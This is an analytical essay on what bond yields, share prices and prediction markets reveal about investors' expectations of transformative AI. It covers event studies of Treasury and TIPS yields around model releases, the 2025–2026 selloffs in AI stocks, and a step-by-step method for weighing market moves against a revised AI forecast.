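The next table compares this with other expectations, using an impatience of 1% and a risk aversion of 1, as in an example by Chow and colleagues.

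| What investors expect over the next ten years | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 1% growth a year | 2% |
| 1% growth, with a 10% chance that savings become worthless | 3.05% |
| 1% growth, with a 20% chance that savings become worthless | 4.23% |
| 80% chance of 1% growth, 20% chance of 30% growth | 4.09% |
| 30% growth for certain | 31% |

A one in five chance of a spectacular boom has nearly the same effect as a one in five chance of extinction, so no one can tell from a high yield alone which of the two investors expect. The boom also raises the rate much less than its average growth would suggest. Average growth in the fourth row is 6.8%. If investors were certain of that growth, the rate would be 7.8%, but uncertainty lowers it by almost half.

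Moderate expectations of AGI would be hard to detect in bond yields. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039. If AGI had a one in four chance of making savings worthless (an invented figure), the chance of that loss by 2039 would be 5%, which would add only about 0.4 percentage points to the yield on a bond maturing that year. But an investor who was sure that AGI would arrive within ten years, and thought it equally dangerous, would want an extra 2.9 points on a ten-year bond.

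Chow and colleagues also compared real rates with growth in past data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Survey forecasts and bond yields from 89 countries showed a similar connection. This is reasonable support for the growth term, but the data have limits. US data on inflation-linked bonds start in 1999, so they cover barely two separate decades, and the data include no growth close to 30% a year. Andrews and Farboodi note that studies using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation found a modest or even negative link.

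Fast growth would not raise interest rates if an extra dollar stayed as valuable to people as they grew richer. This could happen if people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's and growth benefits them all equally, or if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying. A risk of extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted the argument on a forum in January 2023, they concluded from low real rates that markets were decisively rejecting transformative AI within ten years. More than three years later, in an interview for Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still explaining why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. But the level of interest rates also depends on central banks, government borrowing and much else. If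 yields reliably move in the weeks around AI releases, those movements are easier to attribute to AI.

### Yields around 30 release dates

Andrews and Farboodi measured yields around their 30 release dates, which cover major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to the end of 2025. They used two windows, spanning 15 and 30 trading days on either side of a release. The windows start before the release because some outsiders see models before the public does. METR, for instance, had GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

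Yields fell, on average by more than ten basis points at some maturities (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and were still lower about six weeks after the release. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. By the formula, a drop of ten basis points on a ten-year bond corresponds to a drop of about one percentage point in the chance that savings become worthless within ten years. That is a large change for a single model, and the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would predict if the model made transformative AI seem closer.

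Bond yields often move by ten basis points for other reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether random dates could produce the same average. In their permutation test, they drew 5,000 random sets of trading days, each matching the number of real releases in every calendar year, and counted how often yields moved as much on average around those days. The test assumes that companies release models at random times within a year, which is doubtful because a company may rush out its own model when a competitor releases one.

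Their time-shift test avoids that assumption. It keeps the real release dates and shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The test needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so they excluded releases after 7 July 2025, which left 22 dates.

Andrews and Farboodi also tested the releases in two groups, because the Metaculus median date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of them and later around 13 over the short window. The table gives the p-values, which they corrected for testing many maturities at once. Each p-value is the chance of a movement at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields and the test's assumptions hold.

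| Releases | Test | 15-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier median | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with an earlier median | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later median | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with a later median | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

(The time-shift rows use only the releases up to July 2025.)

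For all the releases together, the evidence that bond yields fall is fairly weak. Only one of the four p-values, 0.039, is below the usual 5% threshold, and it comes from the test with the more doubtful assumption. Correcting for the use of two windows doubles it to 0.078. The fall is much clearer around the releases that made Metaculus forecasters expect general AI sooner.

A significant fall in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, since the second group might be noisier. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ranked the releases by how much yields moved and by how much the Metaculus median moved, and compared the two rankings. In the short window, the correlation was 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries and 0.61 for 10-year TIPS, so yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier by more. The corrected p-value was 0.003. In the long window, no correlation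 was above about 0.25 and the p-value was 0.441.

### Few releases and crowded dates

The 30 releases provide less evidence than 30 separate events would, because their windows overlap. Sixteen were in 2025. That November, xAI and Google released models on consecutive days, so the two releases share nearly all their bond prices and Metaculus forecasts but count as two observations in the rank correlation. The long windows add up to 1,830 trading days in a period that had only about 800, and even the short ones add up to 930.

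In their main analysis, Andrews and Farboodi handle the overlap with a regression that assumes the effects of nearby releases add together. This is better than ignoring the overlap, but no regression can separate the effects of two releases a day apart.

Another problem with the average fall is that investors usually know roughly when a big model is coming. If yields predictably fell around releases, traders could profit by buying bonds beforehand, which would bring the fall forward until the pattern disappeared. A consistent forecaster's revisions average out to zero, and investors' revisions should roughly do the same. An average fall over 30 releases therefore suggests a run of surprises in one direction, or luck. The comparison between the two groups of releases avoids this problem because nobody knows in advance which way the Metaculus median will move.

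Andrews and Farboodi found that yields still fell around the releases when they left out any one, two or three of the 17, though some of these omissions made the result statistically insignificant. The result does not depend on the date when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. At longer maturities, it also held when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. The result still held when they drew the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

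Newer data also provides some evidence. The main analysis in Andrews and Farboodi's first version covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. When they added 2025, yields again fell around the releases with an earlier median. This isn't a clean test, because they changed their statistical method between versions and published the first version halfway through 2025. Still, if the pattern were pure luck, it would probably have weakened.

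The effect on bonds is therefore plausible but not established. The best evidence is the link between bond yields and the Metaculus revisions over the short window.

### Why yields might fall on news of faster progress

If the pattern is real, the formula allows two explanations. After each release, investors may have expected lower consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely.

Andrews and Farboodi used a simple version of the theory and interest rates for years more than a decade ahead to calculate how large these changes would have to be. With a risk aversion of 2, the average release would have to lower either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over all 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points.

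Both totals are hard to believe. A yearly chance can fall by 2.93 percentage points only if it starts at least that high, which means at least 26% per decade. Investors would have had to start about as alarmed as some of the most worried AI researchers, then calm down as the models improved. They may have grown more worried again between releases, but the theory doesn't explain why releases would consistently reassure them. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

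One possible explanation for why yields might fall is that the gains from AI go mainly to the rich, who save a larger share of what they receive. If AI makes them richer, they buy more safe assets, which pushes yields down. In a related version, AI benefits shareholders but threatens the wages of people who rely on safe bonds. Those people expect to be poorer even though the economy is growing faster, so they save more.

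The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model of this second version. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The effect on bond yields is negative but small at every maturity. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had instead assumed that each household's share of AI labour would depend on its wealth when the technology arrived. That model gave much higher interest rates in the years before the arrival. Reasonable-looking assumptions about distribution can therefore lead an economist to predict either a rise or a fall in interest rates.

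Another possibility is that AI makes US government debt safer. KfW (2026), a German state-owned development bank, explains that tax revenue grows faster than the economy because people with higher incomes pay higher rates, while much government spending depends on the age of the population. Faster growth would therefore reduce debt relative to the size of the economy, and lenders would accept a lower yield.

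Investors might also expect AI to reduce inflation, which would let the Federal Reserve cut interest rates. In a February 2026 Reuters column, *Bonds swept up in leap of faith on AI productivity*, Dolan suggested this as one reason yields had just fallen amid a burst of AI news. The objection is that building AI takes trillions of dollars of investment, which should push real rates up. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, short-term real rates rose by about three percentage points.

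Some of these explanations have consequences that Andrews and Farboodi could check:

| Explanation | What else should happen | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chance of extreme outcomes fell | Treasuries and TIPS of the same maturity gain equally in price | Long-term Treasuries gained more |
| Long-run growth became more uncertain (lowering yields through caution) | Interest rates for more distant years fall further | No clear difference between years 10 and 20 |
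| Government debt became safer | Insurance against a US default gets cheaper, and company bonds gain less than Treasuries | Neither happened clearly |

The first test works because nobody would care about either kind of bond after human extinction. A lower chance of extinction should therefore raise both prices by the same percentage. The larger gain for Treasuries means something else also changed, perhaps expected long-run inflation. Changed expectations about extreme outcomes could still be part of the cause.

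Expected inflation can't fully explain the fall in yields either, because TIPS yields fell too. A couple of early rate cuts can't easily explain lower interest rates more than a decade ahead.

Bond yields could fall after a release because investors expect lower growth or because they expect the gains to go to wealthy savers, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Investors who expect lower growth think AI will disappoint, while those who expect gains for wealthy savers may also expect an enormous boom. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. They may be right, but investors might also buy bonds if they expected only that shareholders would get somewhat richer and inflation would fall somewhat.

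None of the explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise when AI looked slower than expected, as they should if they fall when it looks faster. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the 13 "slower" releases weren't bad news, because the Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around them, compared with 1.3 points around the 17 "faster" ones. But that probability had passed 95% by the autumn of 2023 and could hardly rise further, so nearly all of the difference comes from the first year of data.

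### Open and closed models

Andrews and Farboodi's main sample consists of closed models, which only their makers can run. Meta, DeepSeek and several other companies release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added these and examined 23 open and 24 closed releases.

| 30-year bonds, 15 trading days after release | Closed models | Open models |
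|---|---|---|
| Treasury yield | 13 to 18 basis points lower | 11 to 15 basis points higher |
| TIPS yield | 7 to 10 basis points lower | 7 to 9 basis points higher |

The two movements roughly cancelled, so the average effect of all 47 releases was close to zero. This would resolve a puzzle in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's estimates, which implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, a very large drop when those yields averaged about 4.25%. If open models were pushing yields back up, the combined effect could be small.

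If yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed model releases, the difference would be hard to explain by investors responding to what AI can do, and therefore to growth or extinction, because both kinds of model use much the same technology. Björkegren suggests that open models let many more firms build their own AI systems, and that these firms would have to borrow to do so. The explanation based on wealthy savers would also fit, because closed models concentrate the profits in a few companies.

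Treasury yields responded differently to open and closed models, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The rise after open releases was less certain on its own, and in some of Björkegren's tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. He also found that his 95% confidence intervals were slightly too narrow, covering the true value about 91–92% of the time.

Overlap between releases is an even bigger problem here. DeepSeek released its open R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Google and OpenAI released closed models on the 30th and 31st. The regression has to split the same few weeks of bond prices into a rise caused by R1 and a fall caused by the other two. That April, Meta released the open Llama 4 nine days before OpenAI released the closed GPT-4.1, during market turmoil over US tariffs. No single release drives Björkegren's result, but with only 47 releases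 it is hard to separate two opposite effects from each other and from other events.

Björkegren also split the releases by how well the models scored, how far they were behind the best model, and whether the Metaculus date moved earlier or later. None of these made a consistent difference. The last result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's, but the two can be reconciled if open and closed models have opposite effects, because mixing them would hide a link between yields and the Metaculus date that exists only for closed models. Björkegren found a hint of such a link, but his estimates were extremely imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample and still saw yields fall around releases where the Metaculus median moved earlier, though with less statistical significance.

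### Rising yields in 2026

Both studies end in 2025, and yields have since risen sharply. Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge* reports that the ten-year Treasury yield reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise to AI. They thought about 70% of AI's share came from expectations of higher productivity and growth, and about 25% from companies borrowing to pay for AI.

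If ING is right, growth expectations due to AI pushed yields in the direction that Chow and colleagues predicted, but only slightly. They would account for 14 basis points of every percentage point by which yields rose. With a risk aversion of 1, that corresponds to 0.14 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is far too little to be transformative. ING's figures are its strategists' estimates, and other investors read the evidence differently. The bond manager PIMCO points out in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that long-term yields have tended to fall around major AI news. PIMCO has money at stake and looked at model releases since 2023, so its reading isn't independent confirmation of Andrews and Farboodi.

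Borrowing by AI companies may have changed how yields respond to AI news. The New York Times' *How the AI borrowing binge helps drive US government bond yields* reports that the five largest companies building AI data centres sold less than $30 billion of bonds a year on average from 2020 to 2024. They sold over $100 billion in 2025 and had passed $200 billion by August 2026. Good news about AI may therefore now lead to many new bonds that compete with Treasuries, which it did not do for most of Andrews and Farboodi's sample.

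One week in the autumn of 2026 is consistent with such a change. Ten-year yields fell by about 17 basis points as investors worried about slowing revenue growth at Anthropic and the falling price of an AI cloud company's debt, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026). In the earlier data, yields had fallen on good news about AI, but this time they fell on bad news. One week is weak evidence, especially since many investors had bet against Treasuries and had to buy them back. Repeating the event study on the 2026 model releases would be a better test, provided it separates news about what models can do from news about how much their makers need to borrow.

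## Why share prices and forecasts move differently

A government bond's payments are fixed, apart from any adjustment for inflation, so its price mostly depends on how much investors value money at the time of those payments. A share entitles its owner to part of one company's profits, and investors have to guess how large those will be. When a share price moves, nobody can tell from the price alone whether investors have changed their minds about the profits or about the value of future money, which is why Andrews and Farboodi studied bonds.

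A share's price is roughly the sum of the profits that investors expect from it, with each year's profit marked down for the wait and the risk:

price = Σ (expected profit in year t) / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly return that investors require. If profits grow at a steady rate g and the company pays them all out, the sum simplifies to

price = next year's profit / (r − g)

Investors expect a hypothetical chipmaker to earn $6 a share next year and its profits to grow by 4% a year after that. They require a return of 10%, so a share costs 6 / (0.10 − 0.04), or $100. Then a laboratory shows how to train equally good AI models with far fewer chips. Investors cut their estimate of the chipmaker's profits by 15% in every future year, and the share price falls to $85.

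A forecaster who reads the same news might count it as one unexpected doubling of the time horizon, because the existing chips can now train better models. If the horizon doubles every four months, her median date moves four months earlier. So the share has lost 15% on news that brings transformative AI slightly closer. The share could have fallen just as far if a rival chipmaker had taken some of the company's customers, but her date would not have changed.

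Other changes can produce the same fall:

| What changes | Before | After | New share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit next year, and later profits in proportion | $6.00 | $5.10 | $85 |
| Yearly growth of profits | 4% | 2.9% | about $85 |
| Required return | 10% | 11.1% | about $85 |

The change in the last row can happen without any news about AI. Investors may require a higher return because interest rates have risen or because they have become more nervous.

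Share prices still depend heavily on profits in the distant future. In the example, 57% of the original $100 comes from profits more than ten years away.

### Three falls in share prices

On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for a US company. Reporters and analysts attributed the fall to R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier. R1 seemed to come close to the best American models at a much lower cost, so investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day.

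Few dated forecasts exist from those weeks, but later ones show no comparable jump. For example, Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecast that August in response to the year's time horizons and large training runs.

In early February 2026, investors sold shares in software and data companies just after Anthropic added plug-ins for legal work and other office tasks to Cowork, its AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16%, and a Goldman Sachs index of US software shares fell about 6%. News reports attributed the falls to fear that agents would do work that customers now pay software companies for.

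Software shares fell because investors expected AI to do more, and forecasters were also becoming more impressed with it. Ajeya Cotra sharply raised her time-horizon forecast that month, and Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their medians forward in April.

The fall of November 2026 was broader and lasted longer. The S&P 500 index of large US companies and the Nasdaq, which has more technology companies, had both reached records in October. Their worst days, and a smaller fall in December, were as follows:

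| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −4.4% | −5.5% | −9.3% |
| 20 November | −3.7% | −5.3% | −13.8% |
| 4 December | −1.5% | −2.4% | −7.8% |

AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) gives three causes for the first fall. High borrowing costs might slow the construction of data centres, critics thought AI shares were in a bubble, and Democratic victories in the midterm elections two days earlier had made government pauses in construction more likely. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on the same day, but AP did not mention it.

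Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, again cited AI spending and the politics of data centres for the fall of 20 November, along with the removal of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, earlier that month. CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) also mentions tighter rules on chip exports. Anthropic, which had gone public that week, fell about 9% on its second day of trading. The news in December was that OpenAI was behind its quarterly revenue targets and that Nvidia would probably file its accounts late, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

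Same-day explanations for share price moves deserve some suspicion. On the morning of 25 November, *Nasdaq sinks about 4 percent as AI rout, fresh Trump tariffs spook* (2026) attributed a steep fall to proposed tariffs and doubts about the returns on AI spending. Both the tariff proposals and the doubts remained at the close, but the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest companies, had by then recovered most of its losses, as The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) reported.

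Forecasters came to expect faster AI progress in the same weeks that share prices fell. The day after the first fall, Cotra wrote that AI was dramatically accelerating AI research. Four days later, Lifland and colleagues brought their dates for automated research into 2027. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi reported only minor changes to his views, because he had already believed similar claims that AI companies had been making for months.

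### How forecasters and investors differ

| | Forecasters | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for active individuals, months or years for surveys | Minutes or days, once they notice the news |
| Horizon | The date of one milestone, however distant | All future profits, but they can sell at any time |
| Reward for being right | Mostly reputation, often years later | Money, as soon as other investors agree |
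| Weight of each opinion | About equal in a simple median | Depends on how much money stands behind it |
| Worlds where money matters less | They can publish the forecast as usual | They gain little from having been right |

The rewards make investors more careful in some ways, but they also make prices harder to interpret. An investor whose forecast for 2030 is right can still go bankrupt in 2027 if she has borrowed too much and her shares fall. Her selling lowers the price even though she sold because she needed cash, not because she changed her mind. The Business Times lists forced selling among the reasons for the November fall. Forecasters face no similar pressure to publish a date they don't believe.

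A median forecast also gives a careful specialist and a casual participant equal weight. Share prices give more weight to investors with more money and confidence, which improves accuracy if those investors are better informed and reduces it if they are merely rich or overconfident.

Investors have reason to bet on transformative AI only if they expect money to be useful afterward. Someone who expects extinction in 2030 can sell her shares and spend the money now, but she can't profit later from having been right. Someone who expects abundance for everyone has little use for a large portfolio. An investor who expects an outcome between these extremes may buy AI shares even if she doubts they are a bargain. Andrews and Farboodi cite Chen (2026) on why AI progress might raise share prices, partly because investors want a hedge. For example, a programmer who fears losing her job could hold AI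 shares as insurance, and would pay more for them than their expected profits justify.

### Are investors slow to believe?

Some investors do miss technical news. DeepSeek published the low training cost of an earlier model in December 2024, but Nvidia's shares did not fall until a month later, a week after R1's release. If investors were only slow, though, they should eventually move in the same direction as forecasters. In February 2026 they reacted to Anthropic's plug-ins within days, selling software shares because they thought AI agents would work.

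Share price movements within a single day also fit poorly with the idea that prices mainly follow beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. On 4 December, Nvidia fell 7.8% and the cloud company Oracle 9.5%, while Anthropic rose 4.1%. If investors had only come to expect transformative AI later, they would presumably have sold all three. The difference is easier to explain if they were judging which companies would earn money from AI. A strategist quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data* called AI's long-term potential "obvious" but worried about expensive financing and slow revenue.

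But the explanation that investors and forecasters are answering different questions could fit any share price, so it also needs a test. Suppose a chipmaker is worth $100 a share if no AI automates all white-collar work before 2028, and $300 if one does. An investor who gives this a 10% chance should value the share at $120. If she adopts the 35–65% range of Lifland and colleagues, she should value it at $170 to $230, even though she cares only about profits. Chip shares did not rise nearly that much in November.

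Perhaps few investors accepted the new dates, or perhaps they accepted them but doubted that shareholders would keep the profits, because of competition, taxes or a government takeover. We can't tell from share prices alone which explanation is right, but most investors probably give the 2027 dates less weight than the AI Futures Project does.

The possibility of a pause makes share prices and forecasts even harder to compare. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while investors have to price in that possibility. Suppose a report raises the chance that AI automates research by a certain date, if there is no pause, from 30% to 45%. Suppose it also frightens governments, and the chance of a pause long enough to prevent this rises from 10% to 50%. The overall chance of automation by that date then falls from 27% to 22.5%. A forecaster who assumes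 no pause would be right to move her date earlier, and a chip investor could be right to sell.

The companies' own investment suggests more optimism. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who use a model to argue that capital spending by large US technology companies implies expectations of high but very uncertain growth. But managers decide that spending, and shareholders were questioning it in November.

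Forecasters and investors ask nearly the same question about revenue. Lifland and colleagues, for example, use the leading AI company's revenue in their model. OpenAI's reported shortfall was immediately bad for Oracle, whose business depends partly on OpenAI. It would affect the forecast only if revenue also slowed at the leading company, whichever that was. A customer's move from OpenAI to Anthropic would matter a great deal to both companies' investors but would hardly change the forecast date for transformative AI.

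The three episodes therefore fit the "different question" explanation better. Investors' slowness explains some of the delay in their reaction to DeepSeek, but not why shares fell on news of better AI. A fuller test would check whether AI shares reliably outperform the market in the months after forecasters move their dates earlier, as they should if investors come to the same view later. There have been only a few large revisions so far, so luck could easily produce or hide that result.

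### Prediction markets on AI milestones

On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date. A price of 15 cents suggests roughly a 15% chance. Like a forecast, the price refers to a specific event, and as with a share price, anyone who thinks it is wrong can try to profit from correcting it.

The wording of the event matters as much here as it does on Metaculus. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists contracts that pay if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. A similar contract on the site Polymarket, whose rules appear in Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*, also accepts an announcement by an official representative. No independent test has to confirm the claim. OpenAI could announce AGI under a loose definition, or build something remarkable and delay the announcement for commercial reasons.

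In April 2026, Solflare's prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. Part of that gap may reflect disagreement about AI, but an announcement is also far easier to produce than a system that meets the institute's definition.

Few people trade these contracts. By June 2026, the Polymarket contract had attracted 504 traders and $78,000 in trades, with $9,139 available to trade against. If its price were five percentage points too high, someone who managed to bet that whole sum against it would expect to make around $500. By comparison, Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. Traders had staked more than $1.4 billion on the midterm elections, according to The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject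 Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test*.

Heavily traded markets also sometimes favour the wrong outcome. The Daily Upside lists three losers from 2026 whom traders had given about an 80%, 95% and nearly 80% chance of winning. Examples chosen after the fact are weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an 80% favourite should lose one time in five.

Contracts with distant deadlines have another problem, because traders have to tie up their money until they are paid. Suppose they could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the site pays no interest on stakes, and all payments come at the deadline. For a contract with n years to run and a price of q, a trader who believes the chance is p should buy it only if

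p / 1.05ⁿ > q

and should bet against it only if

(1 − p) / 1.05ⁿ > 1 − q

Between those limits, she has no reason to trade even if she is sure the price is wrong. For Solflare's April prices, the limits are:

| Deadline | Price | Beliefs that give no reason to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 12–16% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 20–28% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 33–53% |

The 2030 price is therefore compatible with traders putting the chance anywhere from one in three to slightly better than even. In practice, winners are paid soon after an announcement, which lowers the upper limits somewhat. The problem is worst for unlikely events. With four years to run, a contract on an event with a 5% chance can trade at almost 22 cents before betting against it becomes worthwhile. Sites can shrink these ranges by paying interest on stakes.

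A contract's price also depends on how much traders would value the payout. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance, but a dollar would be worth only half as much to traders if it arrived, because everyone would be richer. Ignoring the wait for the payout, they would pay 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50), or 33 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if the milestone arrives. This effect would make transformative AI look less likely than traders believe, whereas the wait tends to make unlikely events look more likely. The effect is probably small for the contracts above, because an announcement by OpenAI need not make anyone richer.

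Forecasters can learn more from contracts that pay within months, such as those on which company will have the best model. The price on the evening before a release shows what people expected. Drew also reports that companies are trying to stop employees from using confidential information to bet. Such bets can make the price more accurate, but the price may then reflect some of the surprise before the release.

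### How to check a revised forecast against prices

A forecaster who has just revised her estimated date for transformative AI can use share prices as further evidence, provided she decides how to interpret them before she looks at them.

1. **Choose the asset.** For a forecast about growth or catastrophe, she should look at long-dated inflation-linked bonds, although economists disagree about which way faster AI should move them. For a forecast about AI taking over particular tasks, she could compare the companies that now sell those tasks with the rest of the market. Comparing two groups of shares removes much of the effect of changing interest rates but, like comparing Treasuries with TIPS, it can tell her almost nothing about the risk of extinction.

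2. **Choose the window.** One to three trading days is usually long enough for shares. The 30-day windows that Andrews and Farboodi used for bonds would, in November 2026, have taken in an election, the removal and return of Nvidia's chief executive, new tariffs and Anthropic's record share sale. She should also check when the information first became public, because Anthropic had published its own estimate of the speed-up weeks before METR's report. On 5 November most US shares rose in the morning before falling, so prices just before and after METR published would be more useful than the closing prices.

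3. **Rule out rival explanations.** The ten-year Treasury yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on 5 November, so rising government yields did not cause that day's fall in shares, though riskier borrowers may still have faced higher costs. On 20 November, Nvidia fell 13.8% and an index of chip companies fell 10.7%, which suggests that only about three points of Nvidia's fall were specific to the company. If elections, tariffs or a scandal could explain the whole movement, she should not count it as news about AI.

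4. **Limit the weight.** A fall in share prices is usually weak evidence about AI, because falls of more than 10% from a record are common. An E*TRADE manager told CBS News that there had been 15 since 1983, or about one every three years, and most had nothing to do with AI. If she thinks November's fall had a 10% chance with fast AI progress and a 12% chance without it, a forecast of 33% drops to 29%.

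A likelihood ratio between about two-thirds and one and a half seems generous enough for a single episode with no obvious rival explanation. It would move a 33% forecast to between 25% and 43%. In November 2026 there were several obvious rival explanations, so a forecaster who had moved her date earlier because of METR's report had little reason to move it later again when Nvidia's share price fell.
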